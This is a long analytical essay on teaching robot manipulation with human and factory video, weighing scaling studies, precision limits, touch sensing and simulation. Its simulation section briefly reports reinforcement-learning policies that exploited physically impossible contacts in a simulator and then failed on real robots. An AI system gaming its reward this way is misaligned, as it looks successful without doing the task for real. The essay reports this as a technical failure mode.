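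Comparing datasets by the hour also favours human video, because people work faster than teleoperated robots. In this study, 100 hours of human video contained roughly 45,000 separate movements, compared with about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. That is a real advantage for anyone paying by the hour. At least for pretraining, HumanScale adds to EgoScale's evidence against An's view that teleoperation is the scarce resource.

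### Small gains and small tests

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, reports the least encouraging results. The team kept about 350 hours of robot data fixed, some of it simulated, and increased the human video a hundredfold, from about 18 hours to 1,850. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a WAM.

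Each of these percentages comes from 240 trials, so the VLA went from 92 successes to 105. Chance alone could produce that difference, since an unchanged policy's count would typically shift by seven or eight if the team ran another 240 trials. If the trials are independent, the VLA's true change could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +14 percentage points. The WAM's range is almost the same, and pooling the two models narrows it to roughly −1 to +12. The team would have needed about 1,250 trials at each data size to reliably detect a gain of 5.5 points.

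The prediction errors make it more likely that the improvement is real. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, both models' error in predicting wrist position, averaged over three training runs, fell with each increase in data, by about a fifth in total. But errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position showed no consistent improvement. Yuan and colleagues suspect that mistakes in reconstructing hands from video obscure these fine movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. If this pattern holds at larger scales, factory footage would mostly teach robots how to reach, although much factory work also depends on finger movements.

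A different team, from GigaAI and Tsinghua University, got the opposite result on fingers. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a WAM on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of 7,831 hours of human video, keeping the robot and simulated data fixed. They tested it on four real tasks: tidying a table, dealing cards, making fruit juice and picking up eggs. Success rose from 50% without human video to 65% with all of it, and a score for partial progress rose from 69.4 to 87.5.

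With 20 trials per task, the gain in success is 12 extra successes in 80 trials, which is only just distinguishable from chance. But both measures improved with each of the four increases in human video. If the video made no difference, the five results would line up from worst to best by chance only about one time in 120.

The same team then added the training signals one at a time. Video without movement labels raised the success rate by only 2.5 points. Adding the paths of the arms raised it by another 3.8 points. Adding finger movements, converted into joint angles for a robot hand, raised it by a further 8.8 points, more than the other two gains combined.

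The results may disagree because the teams described the fingers differently. The EgoStudy team had its models predict fingertip positions. GigaAI used the robot hand's joint angles, as the EgoScale team did after finding fingertip positions less reliable. EgoStudy also stopped at 1,850 hours, and gains in finger control may appear only with more data.

GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 also needed fewer robot demonstrations. With a quarter of the usual number, it reached 40% success, more than π0.5, a leading VLA, reached with the full number. *Physical AI* describes a similar effect in a Toyota Research Institute study, where broad pretraining cut the number of demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. Because robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, this reduction may be the most valuable benefit of extra human video.

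The strongest results come from JD.com's research academy. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) describes pretraining on 10, 25, 50 and 100% of a collection of more than 20,000 hours. After the same training on robot data, the average score on eight pick-and-place tasks rose from 47.8 to 85.6 out of 100 under familiar conditions. With new objects, positions, backgrounds or lighting, it rose from 37.6 to 60.2. As in EgoScale, the scores include partial credit.

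JD's researchers also varied the amount of human video used to train only the component that learns how scenes change, going up to 53,000 hours. They see no sign of a plateau, but the gains under unfamiliar conditions shrank. Going from roughly 5,300 hours to 13,000 raised the score by 10.8 points, or about 8 points per doubling. Going from 13,000 to 53,000 raised it by 4.7 points, or less than 2.5 per doubling, which is a smaller gain than log-linear scaling would predict.

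### Half a million hours in one company

The largest collection with any public results belongs to Generalist AI, a start-up founded in 2024 in San Mateo, California. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes training on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Most of the other studies rely on ordinary head-camera video. Generalist's recordings come from what it calls "data hands", wearable pincers that capture small movements along with images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

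Generalist reports a power law linking the amount of pretraining data to the model's error in predicting the next action after it has adapted to a set of tasks, such as handling clothes. It uses the curve to estimate how much more data a customer's job would need, but the curve doesn't show how often the robot finishes the job. According to *Physical AI*, Generalist's models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve.

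Five months later the company announced a successor. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* puts the collection at half a million hours, and The Robot Report gives the company's main result as 99% average success on tasks where earlier models reached 64%. Each task took about an hour of robot data. This is a big jump for a collection that slightly less than doubled. But Generalist also redesigned the model and trained it from scratch, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the extra hours. The company acknowledges that the model "does not solve all tasks".

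Recording half a million hours would take 250 people a year of full-time work. A start-up with no national workforce behind it has gathered about 25 times as much data as EgoScale used, and its first announcement included the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

### Is prediction error a good guide?

Much of this evidence consists of validation loss, which researchers can measure without running a robot. It averages the error over every moment of a recording, but success can depend on a few of those moments. A robot could follow a person's movements closely through nearly all of a syringe task and still fail because its thumb slid off the plunger.

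The measure seems to work best when a team changes only the amount of data. In EgoScale, loss and task completion improved together across the five dataset sizes. The EgoStudy team saw the same agreement at the three sizes where it ran simulated trials. *Physical AI* also cites a self-driving study, based on 500,000 hours of driving, in which prediction and simulated driving both improved as the computing power used for training grew.

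Validation loss can mislead when something besides the amount of data changes too. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which researchers saved copies of a policy during training, and the copy with the lowest validation loss performed significantly worse than the one that completed the most tasks. This makes HumanScale's comparison with robot data less certain than its clean curves suggest, because the two versions learned from different kinds of recording.

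Hours are also a rough measure of demonstration data, because repetitive footage adds little new information. According to *Physical AI*, training a language model on the same text more than about four times brings rapidly shrinking returns. Similarly, a million hours from a few production lines might be only as useful as a much smaller, more varied dataset.

The tests cover few tasks. EgoScale's curve comes from five tasks, GigaWorld's from four and JD's from eight, mostly on tabletops. None of the tests put a robot on a working production line, where it would have to repeat a job for hours while parts and lighting changed.

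### Good and poor demonstrators

The value of an hour of recording also depends on who made it. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using demonstrations from two skilled and two inexperienced teleoperators. They trained simple policies on 10 to 100 demonstrations of two simulated tasks, then calculated how many poor demonstrations it took to match the success rate achieved with a given number of good ones.

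When the robot had 25 seconds to fit a square nut over a rod, it needed 1.55 times as many poor demonstrations as good ones to perform equally well, so 62 poor ones were as useful as 40 good ones. With 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. Most of the difference came from speed, because the inexperienced operators took nearly twice as long and policies trained on their demonstrations were slow too. On the other task, moving a can between bins, extra time reduced the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61.

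Developers may be able to fix some of the slowness after recording. The GigaAI team trained one policy on demonstrations played at normal, double and triple speed. At the triple-speed setting, it tidied a table in about half the usual time and succeeded in 90% of trials. Skipping steps in a policy trained at normal speed cut success to 50%. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, instead reduces each recording to a few key positions, which removes differences in pace and small habitual movements.

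Mixing operators also made the data less useful. Datasets that were half good and half poor needed 13% more demonstrations than the value of each group would predict. In one comparison, with 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds allowed, the mixed set gave a 47% success rate, below the 52% from poor demonstrations alone. Perhaps so few examples are not enough for a policy to learn well from different ways of doing the same thing. That would be a reason to use a small, consistent group of operators for post-training, even if the pretraining footage comes from thousands of people.

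Guo and colleagues calculated that on the nut task with the 25-second limit, the inexperienced operators were the cheaper choice only if they earned less than about a third of the skilled operators' hourly pay. International wage gaps are often wider than that. For example, Shoba Kirubakaran's 40 cents an hour is roughly an eighteenth of the US federal minimum wage. The operators in the study were inexperienced at steering a robot, a skill that a worker wearing a head camera doesn't need, and Kirubakaran already knows how to pack aprons. So a low-wage country could probably afford to use less practised teleoperators, and it would have no obvious skill disadvantage in head-camera video.

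### What ten times more data would buy

Expanding from EgoScale's 20,000 hours to 200,000 would cost a developer between $2.7 million and $9 million, at the $15 to $50 an hour implied by industry estimates. Ninety people could record the extra 180,000 hours in a year if every hour were usable, or 180 people if half were.

Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings. If each doubling added 0.095, EgoScale's completion score would rise from 0.71 to about 1.03. The score can't exceed 1, so the gains would have to shrink. The robots might come close to mastering those five tasks, or they might level off well short of that.

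The other studies found quite different gains. The table shows each study's gain for a tenfold increase in human video, assuming gains were log-linear between the smallest and largest amounts. All scores are out of 100.

| Study | Hours of human video | What the team measured | Change | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Completion of five real tasks | 30 to 71 | 32 |
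| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, whole policy | About 2,000 to 20,000 | Score under familiar conditions | 47.8 to 85.6 | 38 |
| | | Score under unfamiliar conditions | 37.6 to 60.2 | 23 |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, one component | About 5,300 to 53,000 | Score under familiar conditions | 83.1 to 97.5 | 14 |
| | | Score under unfamiliar conditions | 56.9 to 72.4 | 16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 18 to 1,850 | VLA success in simulation | 38.3 to 43.8 | 3 |
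| | | WAM success in simulation | 39.6 to 45.4 | 3 |

Some of the spread comes from scoring, since partial credit rises before a robot can finish any task. Some comes from the models' other training data. The two largest gains are for models pretrained only on human video, which had little to build on when the amount of video was smallest. The models in EgoStudy also had robot recordings throughout, as did JD's in the tests that varied a single component. A company that already has plenty of robot data should therefore expect gains nearer the bottom of the table.

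China has nearly eight times as many manufacturing workers as the United States. If both countries recorded the same share of their workers for the same number of hours, China would have just under three doublings more footage. That would give it a lead of about 28 points on EgoScale's trend, or 2 to 3 points on EgoStudy's. An American developer could close the gap by recording eight times as large a share of American manufacturing workers, or by buying footage from India.

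Each further step also costs ten times as much as the one before. At the same prices, going from 200,000 hours to 2 million would cost $27 million to $90 million, and the next step, to 20 million, would cost $270 million to $900 million. A lead in recordings is therefore much cheaper to narrow than to widen, since a latecomer could stay one step behind the leader for about a tenth of the leader's spending.

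One step could still matter a great deal commercially. A robot that packs 1,000 aprons a day and succeeds 90% of the time leaves 100 mistakes for someone to fix, while one that succeeds 99% of the time leaves ten. That improvement might turn a robot that is not worth using into one that can replace a worker. Published tests are too small to measure the difference. A robot that succeeds in all of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven, so nobody can yet say how many hours of recordings it takes to get from 90% to 99%.

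## Does factory footage teach skills that carry over?

Video of people working with their hands teaches robots skills that carry over to new surroundings, and varied video usually teaches more than the same amount of repetitive video. There seems to be no published study comparing factory video with household video, so it is unknown whether factory video works as well. Precise assembly is harder to teach, because the number of demonstrations needed rises very rapidly as parts fit more tightly, and a camera can't record what workers feel with their fingers.

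### What carried over from 50,000 hours

The fullest evidence comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*. They pretrained world-action models on 100 to 50,000 hours of head-camera video with estimated hand movements, then gave every model the same 50 robot demonstrations of each of 50 two-armed tabletop tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. They tested the models in three conditions: the setting shown in the demonstrations, the same setting with new backgrounds and table textures, and a harder version that added clutter, different lighting and small changes in table height.

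In the familiar setting, human video made almost no difference. The team's stronger model succeeded 87.9% of the time without it and between 87.4% and 89.0% of the time with it, regardless of the amount. With new backgrounds, the model's success rate rose from 29.2% without human video to 49.1% with 100 hours and 73.2% with 50,000. In the hardest condition, it rose from 7.7% to 21.5% and then 42.9%. From 100 hours upwards, each tenfold increase in video added about 8 or 9 percentage points in the two unfamiliar conditions.

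Human video also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed. With new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video and given five demonstrations per task beat a model given 50 demonstrations and no human video. At 5,000 hours, human video beat an equal amount of robot recordings by 52.3% to 45.6%. This is better evidence than HumanScale's comparison of the two, which used only prediction error.

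An hour of human video was worth much less robot data in another study, *Zeva-Ego* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). There, 10,000 hours of human video raised success in RoboTwin from 63.8% to 75.3%, about as much as 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations did. The team started from π0.5, a policy already trained on a great deal of robot data, and much of their video had no measured hand movements. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

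Ma and colleagues also tested physical robots on stacking paper cups, folding towels, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk, with 50 demonstrations of each task. Under the same conditions as the demonstrations, pretraining on 50,000 hours of human video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5%. When the team changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, pretraining raised average success from 2.5% to 67.5%, or from one success in 40 trials to 27, a difference too large to be luck. But the robots were still doing tasks they had been shown, and only the appearance of the table had changed.

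A harder test, which researchers call zero-shot, is whether a robot can do a task with no demonstrations of it. The team trained a second model on 14,618 hours of robot recordings, with or without human video, and gave it a picture of the desired result. Across 20 real tasks, average success was 20.0% with robot data alone, 26.0% with 15,901 hours of human video added, and 30.5% with 45,938 hours. The robot succeeded at least once on 10, 14 and 16 of the tasks, respectively.

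With ten trials per task, individual results are noisy. Success at lifting a block, for example, fell from 80% to 30% as the amount of human video grew. No version plugged a cable into a power strip, or opened a drawer and put something inside. Adding so much human video, about three quarters of the training mixture, also hurt performance on the hardest tasks. When the team raised the robot share of each training batch to half, success on the ten hardest tasks rose from 19% to 27%, although the average over all 20 fell to 29.0%.

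More than 40,000 of the 50,000 hours came from the internet, so these results are good evidence about varied human video but only weak evidence about factory video.

### Variety against repetition

The finding that varied demonstrations help more than repeated ones goes back to a 2024 study by Lin, Hu and colleagues, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. As they added new objects and places to the training data, their policies handled unfamiliar objects and places better, following a power law. Extra demonstrations with the same object or in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for policies to succeed about 90% of the time in new places.

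Those policies each learned a single task. Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison for pretraining, using a commercial collection called EgoSuite. They built two series of datasets, each with 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours of video. In one series, the tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks in 222 scenes to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes. The other series covered all 2,288 tasks at every size, so its 100-hour dataset had less than three minutes of video for each task.

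The series that grew in variety improved faster. With new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours added 4.73 points more than in the series with fixed variety, and 4.50 points more in the hardest condition. The paper recommends increasing variety and hours together. But both series end with the same 5,000-hour dataset, so the steeper line must start lower. That means 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks gave better results than 100 hours covering 62 tasks, by something like 8 points with new backgrounds if the two fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours.

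Footage from a production line is far narrower than footage of 62 tasks in 222 scenes. If the penalty keeps growing as the footage gets narrower, 100 hours from one worker packing aprons would do much worse than the narrowest dataset in this test.

EgoStudy contains a more dramatic result that deserves less weight. Yuan and colleagues compared models pretrained on human video from EgoDex alone, a public collection of 194 tabletop tasks, to models pretrained on a similar number of hours from several sources. On held-out robot recordings, the EgoDex-only models' error in predicting wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. Narrow video is unlikely to have caused all of that difference, because cutting the human video from 1,850 hours to 18 in the same study raised the error by at most about a quarter. The paper acknowledges that the two groups of models also differed in robot supervision,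 which probably explains much of the gap.

Huang and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and varied only how many kinds of task the video covered. Narrow and intermediate coverage gave nearly the same results, and only the broadest coverage clearly improved them, reaching 70.2% success. They conclude that much of the value lies in the long tail of unusual activities.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Ego4WAM*. They started with 1,000 hours covering the 500 most common tasks in their data, about two hours per task. Expanding to 4,000 hours of the same tasks raised the score for generalization in a simulator from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 100, and the score for long multi-step tasks from 12.0 to 16.2. When they instead added rarer tasks at two hours each, they needed 12,000 hours and 6,000 tasks to reach 7.0 and 16.2, and scores for precise work fell. At equal hours,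 denser coverage of common tasks was also better on several measures.

One caveat is that Sun and colleagues trained every version for the same number of steps, so the models with the most video trained on each hour fewer times. All the scores are also low, and the difference between 7.0 and 7.8 may not mean much.

The two sets of results can both be right if variety matters most while a collection is still narrow. Going from 62 tasks to a few hundred would then help a lot, while going from a few thousand to several thousand would help much less. In that case, a country would need several hours of each common movement, such as picking, inserting, folding, fastening and packing, rather than footage of every trade. The footage would have to come from enough people and places that the model doesn't just learn how one worker does the job at one bench.

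### The missing test

To measure the value of factory footage directly, researchers could pretrain one model on factory video and an identical model on the same number of hours of household video, adapt both with the same robot demonstrations, and test them on household and industrial jobs. No published study appears to have done this with Egocentric-10K or Egocentric-100K, though both are free to download.

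Developers use factory footage mixed with other sources. Huang and colleagues pooled 4,439 hours from Egocentric-10K with Ego4D, EgoDex and EgoVerse, a shared academic and industrial collection. Factory video made up roughly 43% of that pool. The gain they measured is therefore compatible with a large share of factory footage, but nobody can tell from the result whether the factory hours contributed more or less than their share.

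*RxBrain* (2026), which describes a model for robot reasoning, also lists Egocentric-10K among its pooled sources. It notes that hands are visible and active in an unusually high proportion of the footage. This is an advantage over much everyday video, in which people walk about, talk or look away from what they're doing, and it could partly make up for the repetition.

The factory datasets also lack movement labels, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Ma and colleagues pretrained a model on 1,000 hours of video without hand-movement labels, it succeeded 13.0% of the time with new backgrounds, compared with 34.8% when half of the video was labelled. Sun and colleagues got much more out of unlabelled video. Training on 15,000 hours of it raised average success on their simulated benchmark from 3.15% to 9.45%, and adding a stage with labels raised it only to 10.78%. If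 this result holds up, factory clips would be useful even when software can't track the hands, because the clips still show how objects move when someone handles them.

New datasets may make the comparison easier. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) contains first-person video of skilled work with task types and descriptions of the actions, so developers could select only the industrial work.

### Filming the workplace where the robot will work

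Factory video is more clearly useful when the robot will do the job shown in it. Sun and colleagues taught a two-armed robot to put objects in a basket from 300 robot demonstrations. It succeeded 60% of the time with familiar objects and 10% with new ones. Adding human demonstrations that included the new objects, filmed with a head camera, raised success with those objects to 60%. In new surroundings, similar footage raised success only from 0% to 20%.

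Matched footage of this kind can replace some robot demonstrations, but not all of them. In a cloth-folding task, 500 human demonstrations made up for cutting the robot demonstrations from 300 to 100. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human footage wasn't enough until the team also pretrained the robot on a broad collection of tasks, after which it reached 80% success in the familiar setting. Huang and colleagues estimate that about 1.5 matched human recordings could replace one robot demonstration in their three laboratory tasks, which included picking up test tubes and pouring water.

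A company can buy varied footage, but only someone with access to a particular bench can record how workers handle the parts there. A manufacturer introducing a new component could film its workers handling it for a day and then need far fewer robot demonstrations. Such recordings would help whoever automates that factory but would be of limited use as a national stockpile.

### The price of a tighter fit

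Most of the tasks so far tolerate small errors, such as a towel folded two centimetres out of place. A connector two millimetres out of place doesn't go in. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations a robot needs as the tolerance shrinks. They trained more than 100 policies in a simulator to insert a square peg into a hole, stack thin blocks or roll a ball to a target.

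At each tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. In the peg task, each doubling of the demonstrations cut the failure rate by about 39% when the clearance between peg and hole was 10 mm, about 22% at 5 mm, and about 12% at 4 mm.

To find the number of demonstrations N needed for a chosen success rate, they fitted the formula

log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, and m and n are constants fitted for each task and success rate. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its published constants agree with one another only if the base is 2. The important term is c, the tightest clearance the system can ever handle. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does N.

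For the peg task, c is 2.35 mm, and for 90% success, m is 28.62 and n is 7.42. With a clearance of 10 mm, log₂ N is 28.62 / 7.65 + 7.42, or 11.16, so the robot needs about 2,300 demonstrations. With a clearance of 5 mm, log₂ N is 28.62 / 2.65 + 7.42, or 18.22, so it needs about 305,000, more than 130 times as many.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | For 70% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
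| 10 mm | 430 | 730 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 1,700 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 9,400 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 100,000 | 28.5 million |

At An's figure of 200 teleoperated demonstrations per worker per day, collecting 305,000 would take one person about six years, and 28.5 million would take 570 people a year. Both totals are extrapolations, and the training sets the paper mentions contain only 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the totals don't make a firm case for a large workforce. No number of demonstrations would be enough for tolerances below 2.35 mm, which much assembly work requires.

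The limit can change even if the peg stays the same, however. Xu and colleagues lowered c by adding a camera to the robot's wrist and by using a more effective expert to produce the demonstrations. Because N depends steeply on c, a better sensor can save more demonstrations than a large workforce could record.

That advice is hard to apply to head-camera footage. When Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras to a robot whose model had learned only from head-camera video, its success rate with new backgrounds fell from 46.1% to about 33% or 34%. Either a different model design or an extra training stage on human video that included wrist cameras removed most of the loss. Factories that want their recordings to help with precise work should probably put cameras on workers' wrists as well as their heads.

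The law also describes policies trained from scratch on a single task, using scripted demonstrations in a simulator. Pretraining might lower the whole curve, and using physical robots might raise it.

### Robots on car-factory tasks

The best test on industrial work is *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (November 2026), by Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues from the company Mimic Robotics and the carmaker BMW. They picked out about 40 candidate tasks from the work people do by hand in car plants and recorded 31 of them with real components and fixtures. The recordings total 296 hours, of which 219 are teleoperation and 77 come from people wearing a torso camera and gloves with wrist cameras.

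They used the recordings to train FLUX-mimic, a world-action model, and tested it on four tasks: mounting a control unit on a bracket, inserting a control unit into a fixture, sorting soft foam parts into slots, and clipping a cable along a door panel. They compared it with π0.5, adapted to the same tasks, and with simpler policies that each learned one task. On a robot with human-like hands, FLUX-mimic averaged 82.8% success, compared with 52.6% for the simpler policies and 27.6% for π0.5. FLUX-mimic's lowest score was 61.1%, on the cable task.

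On a second robot with two-fingered grippers, FLUX-mimic and π0.5 tied at 60% over two tasks. π0.5's developers report no industrial tasks in its pretraining data, so industrial pretraining brought no visible advantage on this robot, though a test with 40 trials per model could easily have missed a modest advantage. The poor result for π0.5 on the other robot probably has more to do with that robot's hands, because π0.5 had learned mainly from robots with grippers.

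FLUX-mimic also needed little labelled data. On the foam parts, it succeeded 45% of the time after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% after two hours and 95% after eight. π0.5 reached 82.5% with the full 32 hours, and the simpler policy reached 70%.

These figures somewhat understate what the model had seen. Its video backbone had already trained on the team's whole industrial collection, including video of the foam task. It had also trained on millions of hours of general video, including hundreds of thousands of hours of people or robots handling things. Chisari and colleagues didn't train a version without the industrial footage, so they can't separate its contribution from that of the general video.

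Even so, a carmaker and a small company reached useful success rates on real parts with 296 hours of their own recordings, about seven and a half weeks of work for one person. They attribute the difficulty of industrial work to limited access to specialised hardware, components and fixtures. That access depends on cooperation with manufacturers, which both Germany and China have.

The tests took place in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and a plain background, and 82.8% is well below what a production line would accept.

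### What the camera can't feel

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics, thinks developers are recording the wrong thing. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human skill depends on touch, which video of hands doesn't capture. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips fumbled for a long time to light a match, though they could see it clearly. He also says that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and pictures, and that nothing comparable exists for touch.

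Several results fit his argument. In EgoStudy, more human video had no consistent effect on fingertip prediction, and no amount of it enabled the zero-shot robot to plug in a cable. *JoyAI-RA 0.1* (2026), an earlier JD.com model, improved from 0.56 to 0.74 on real tasks when its developers added human video, but remained weaker on tasks that needed delicate execution or close coordination. Huang and colleagues call touch and force feedback a promising next step for moments when the hand hides the object from the camera.

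The car-factory results are the best evidence for relying on cameras rather than touch. FLUX-mimic inserted control units into a fixture 85% of the time using three cameras and the robot's own readings of its position. Sun and colleagues found that 15,000 hours of unlabelled video raised success on precise simulated tasks from 1.25% to 16.25%. Vision can evidently do some of the work that people do by touch, though a 16% success rate is weak evidence for this.

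Other developers accept Brooks's point about ordinary video and have started to record touch. Ma and colleagues cite Being-H0.8, a model that learns from human recordings to predict touch as well as images. Chisari and colleagues cite RH20T, a robot dataset that pairs images with force and sound, and a 2026 study in which Kernbach and colleagues taught robots to insert connectors using force readings. These projects show that developers can record touch, but not yet that they can afford to record it from thousands of workers.

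If touch turns out to be necessary, the million hours of factory video already in circulation would lose much of their value for assembly work, and somebody would have to record those jobs again with sensors on the workers' hands. Countries with willing factories would then get a second chance to lead. The equipment would cost more than a head camera, but not prohibitively more. A thousand people could record a million usable hours in a year, and motion-capture gloves for them would cost $2 million at $2,000 a person, before adding touch sensors.

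## Can simulation, internet video or robots' own practice replace recorded workers?

Simulation can already replace most human recordings for picking up and placing rigid objects, and internet video can replace much of the general footage that developers buy from factories. Both do worse with cloth, cables and tight-fitting parts. Robots may eventually learn those jobs better by practising at work than from recordings, but they first have to be good enough to use there.

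Some results from 2025 and 2026 contradict An's claim that synthetic data can only amplify real recordings.

### How a robot learns in a simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates how objects move when a robot touches them and draws what the robot's cameras would see. In sim-to-real transfer, developers train a policy on this simulated experience and then run it on a physical robot. They start by building a scene from three-dimensional models, such as a robot, a table and a mug, and giving each object a mass and a friction value.

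Developers can write a script that produces demonstrations in simulation, so no person has to perform the task. For example, a planning program chooses a spot on a mug to grip, works out a path that avoids collisions and runs the movement through the physics simulation. The developers keep the attempts that succeed.

Developers can also multiply a few human demonstrations. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, cut simulated demonstrations into segments, each tied to one object, and moved the segments to fit new scenes. Write O for the mug's pose in the original recording, O′ for its pose in the new scene and T(t) for the gripper's pose at time t. The new path is

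T′(t) = O′ · O⁻¹ · T(t)

which keeps the gripper in the same place relative to the mug, wherever the mug stands. For each of their kitchen tasks, the team turned 100 human demonstrations into 10,000.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries movements, gets a score for each attempt and gradually learns to use the high-scoring ones more often. Simulators suit this method because a policy can fail millions of times without breaking anything.

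A simulated mug never looks or behaves quite like a real one. One way developers deal with the difference is to vary the simulation at random. For *MolmoB0T* (2026), a team at the Allen Institute for AI varied the lights, surface textures, friction, inertia, joint damping and camera positions. A policy that works in thousands of random versions has a fair chance of working in the real world, even if none of them matched it exactly.

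Engineers can also measure the real objects and adjust the simulated friction and mass to match, a method called system identification. This takes real data and a lot of work. According to *TDC* (2026), a paper on contact forces, simulators' simplified models of contact still can't fully capture what happens when real surfaces touch.

Maddukuri and colleagues avoided exact matching. They built what they call digital cousins, scenes with the same robot, the same goal and the same kinds of object and furniture as the real task, but not the same individual objects. They then trained each policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, minimizing

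L = α · L(sim) + (1 − α) · L(real)

where each L is a prediction error and α is the share of simulated examples in the mixture. The share matters a great deal. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of a humanoid moving a cup, the best mixture was 99% simulated, and the robot succeeded 95% of the time. Raising the share to 99.5% and then 99.9% cut success to as low as 60%, so even the last 1% of real examples contributed something that the simulator couldn't.

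### Why walking transfers more easily than handling

Simulation works well for robots that walk, run or do backflips. According to an interview in Nautilus, robots can now run a half marathon faster than a person, but this doesn't make them nearly as good with their hands.

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, explains that handling depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations of the material, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. Engineers can't measure these accurately enough to simulate them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

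Simulating a walking robot involves fewer unknowns than simulating one that handles objects. Developers mostly have to model the robot itself, and they know its weight and dimensions. The floor is usually rigid and fixed. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the robot can correct on the next step, but a peg that is a centimetre off won't go into its hole. Cloth and cables are also hard to model because cloth can fold in countless ways, with its layers rubbing against each other, and cables bend, twist and spring back.

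Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the policy finds whatever movements score best, even if they work only in the simulator. *ConCent* (2026) describes part-insertion policies that learned to exploit physically impossible contacts and then failed on a physical robot. A simulator might let the corner of a part sink slightly into the wall of a hole, where real metal would jam.

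### What simulation can already teach

Maddukuri and colleagues tested six tasks on two robots, an arm in a kitchen and a humanoid at a table. Policies trained on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded 45.3% of the time on average, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 83.2%. One task, closing a cupboard door, went from 10% to 100%, and without it the average gain is about 27 points instead of 38. Simulation also helped with objects that the real demonstrations didn't include, raising the humanoid's success rate on them from 10% to 80%.

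Other teams dropped real demonstrations. For *GraspVLA*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) generated a billion simulated images of an arm gripping 10,680 objects, which took 160 graphics cards ten days. They also used ordinary web images to teach the model to find objects by name. A physical arm picked up the requested object in about 90% of 300 trials, even when the simulated data contained no objects of that kind.

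They also trained two versions of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the same simulated data. The version without π0's original pretraining on real robots did better in all ten test conditions. But gripping is only one skill, and it tolerates errors fairly well.

*MolmoB0T* covered more tasks, with 1.7 million scripted demonstrations of picking, placing and opening things in simulation. In 120 real pick-and-place trials, its best policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real recordings. Much of that margin came from the model's design. A model with π0's design, trained on the same simulated data, reached 46.5%, about level with π0.5. Matching π0.5 is still striking for a policy trained without data from real robots. The result also goes against An's claim, since no person demonstrated any of the movements, though people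 did build the libraries of objects and rooms.

The broadest comparison is *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University. The researchers generated 7,433 hours of simulated demonstrations, including folding clothes and pouring liquids. They pretrained a model with π0's design on this data alone and compared it with the official π0, which Physical Intelligence had pretrained using its own private recordings. Both models had the same further training on each test task before they were compared.

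On 49 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, the model with simulated pretraining succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the official π0 and 23.5% for a model without pretraining. In cluttered scenes, the rates were 26.5%, 20.0% and 2.5% respectively. The team also tested nine tasks on physical robots, with 30 trials each. The model with simulated pretraining did 6.2 percentage points better than π0 on five ordinary tasks and about as well on four harder ones, including folding garments and zipping up a bag. With so few trials, the safe conclusion is that the two kinds of pretraining worked about equally well.

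Simulated demonstrations were much cheaper than teleoperated ones. Tian and colleagues put the cost of a simulated demonstration at less than $0.003, so the computing for all 630,000 cost under $1,900, or about 25 cents per hour of data. Teleoperating the same number of hours would cost more than $740,000 at Wing's figure of over $100 an hour. The comparison leaves out the cost of the engineers who built the simulation, but they only have to build it once.

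Cheap simulated data is as available to China as to its rivals. GraspVLA and InternData-A1 both came from largely Chinese teams that generated their data on gaming graphics cards, although GraspVLA's images were made with Nvidia's simulation software.

### Where transfer fails

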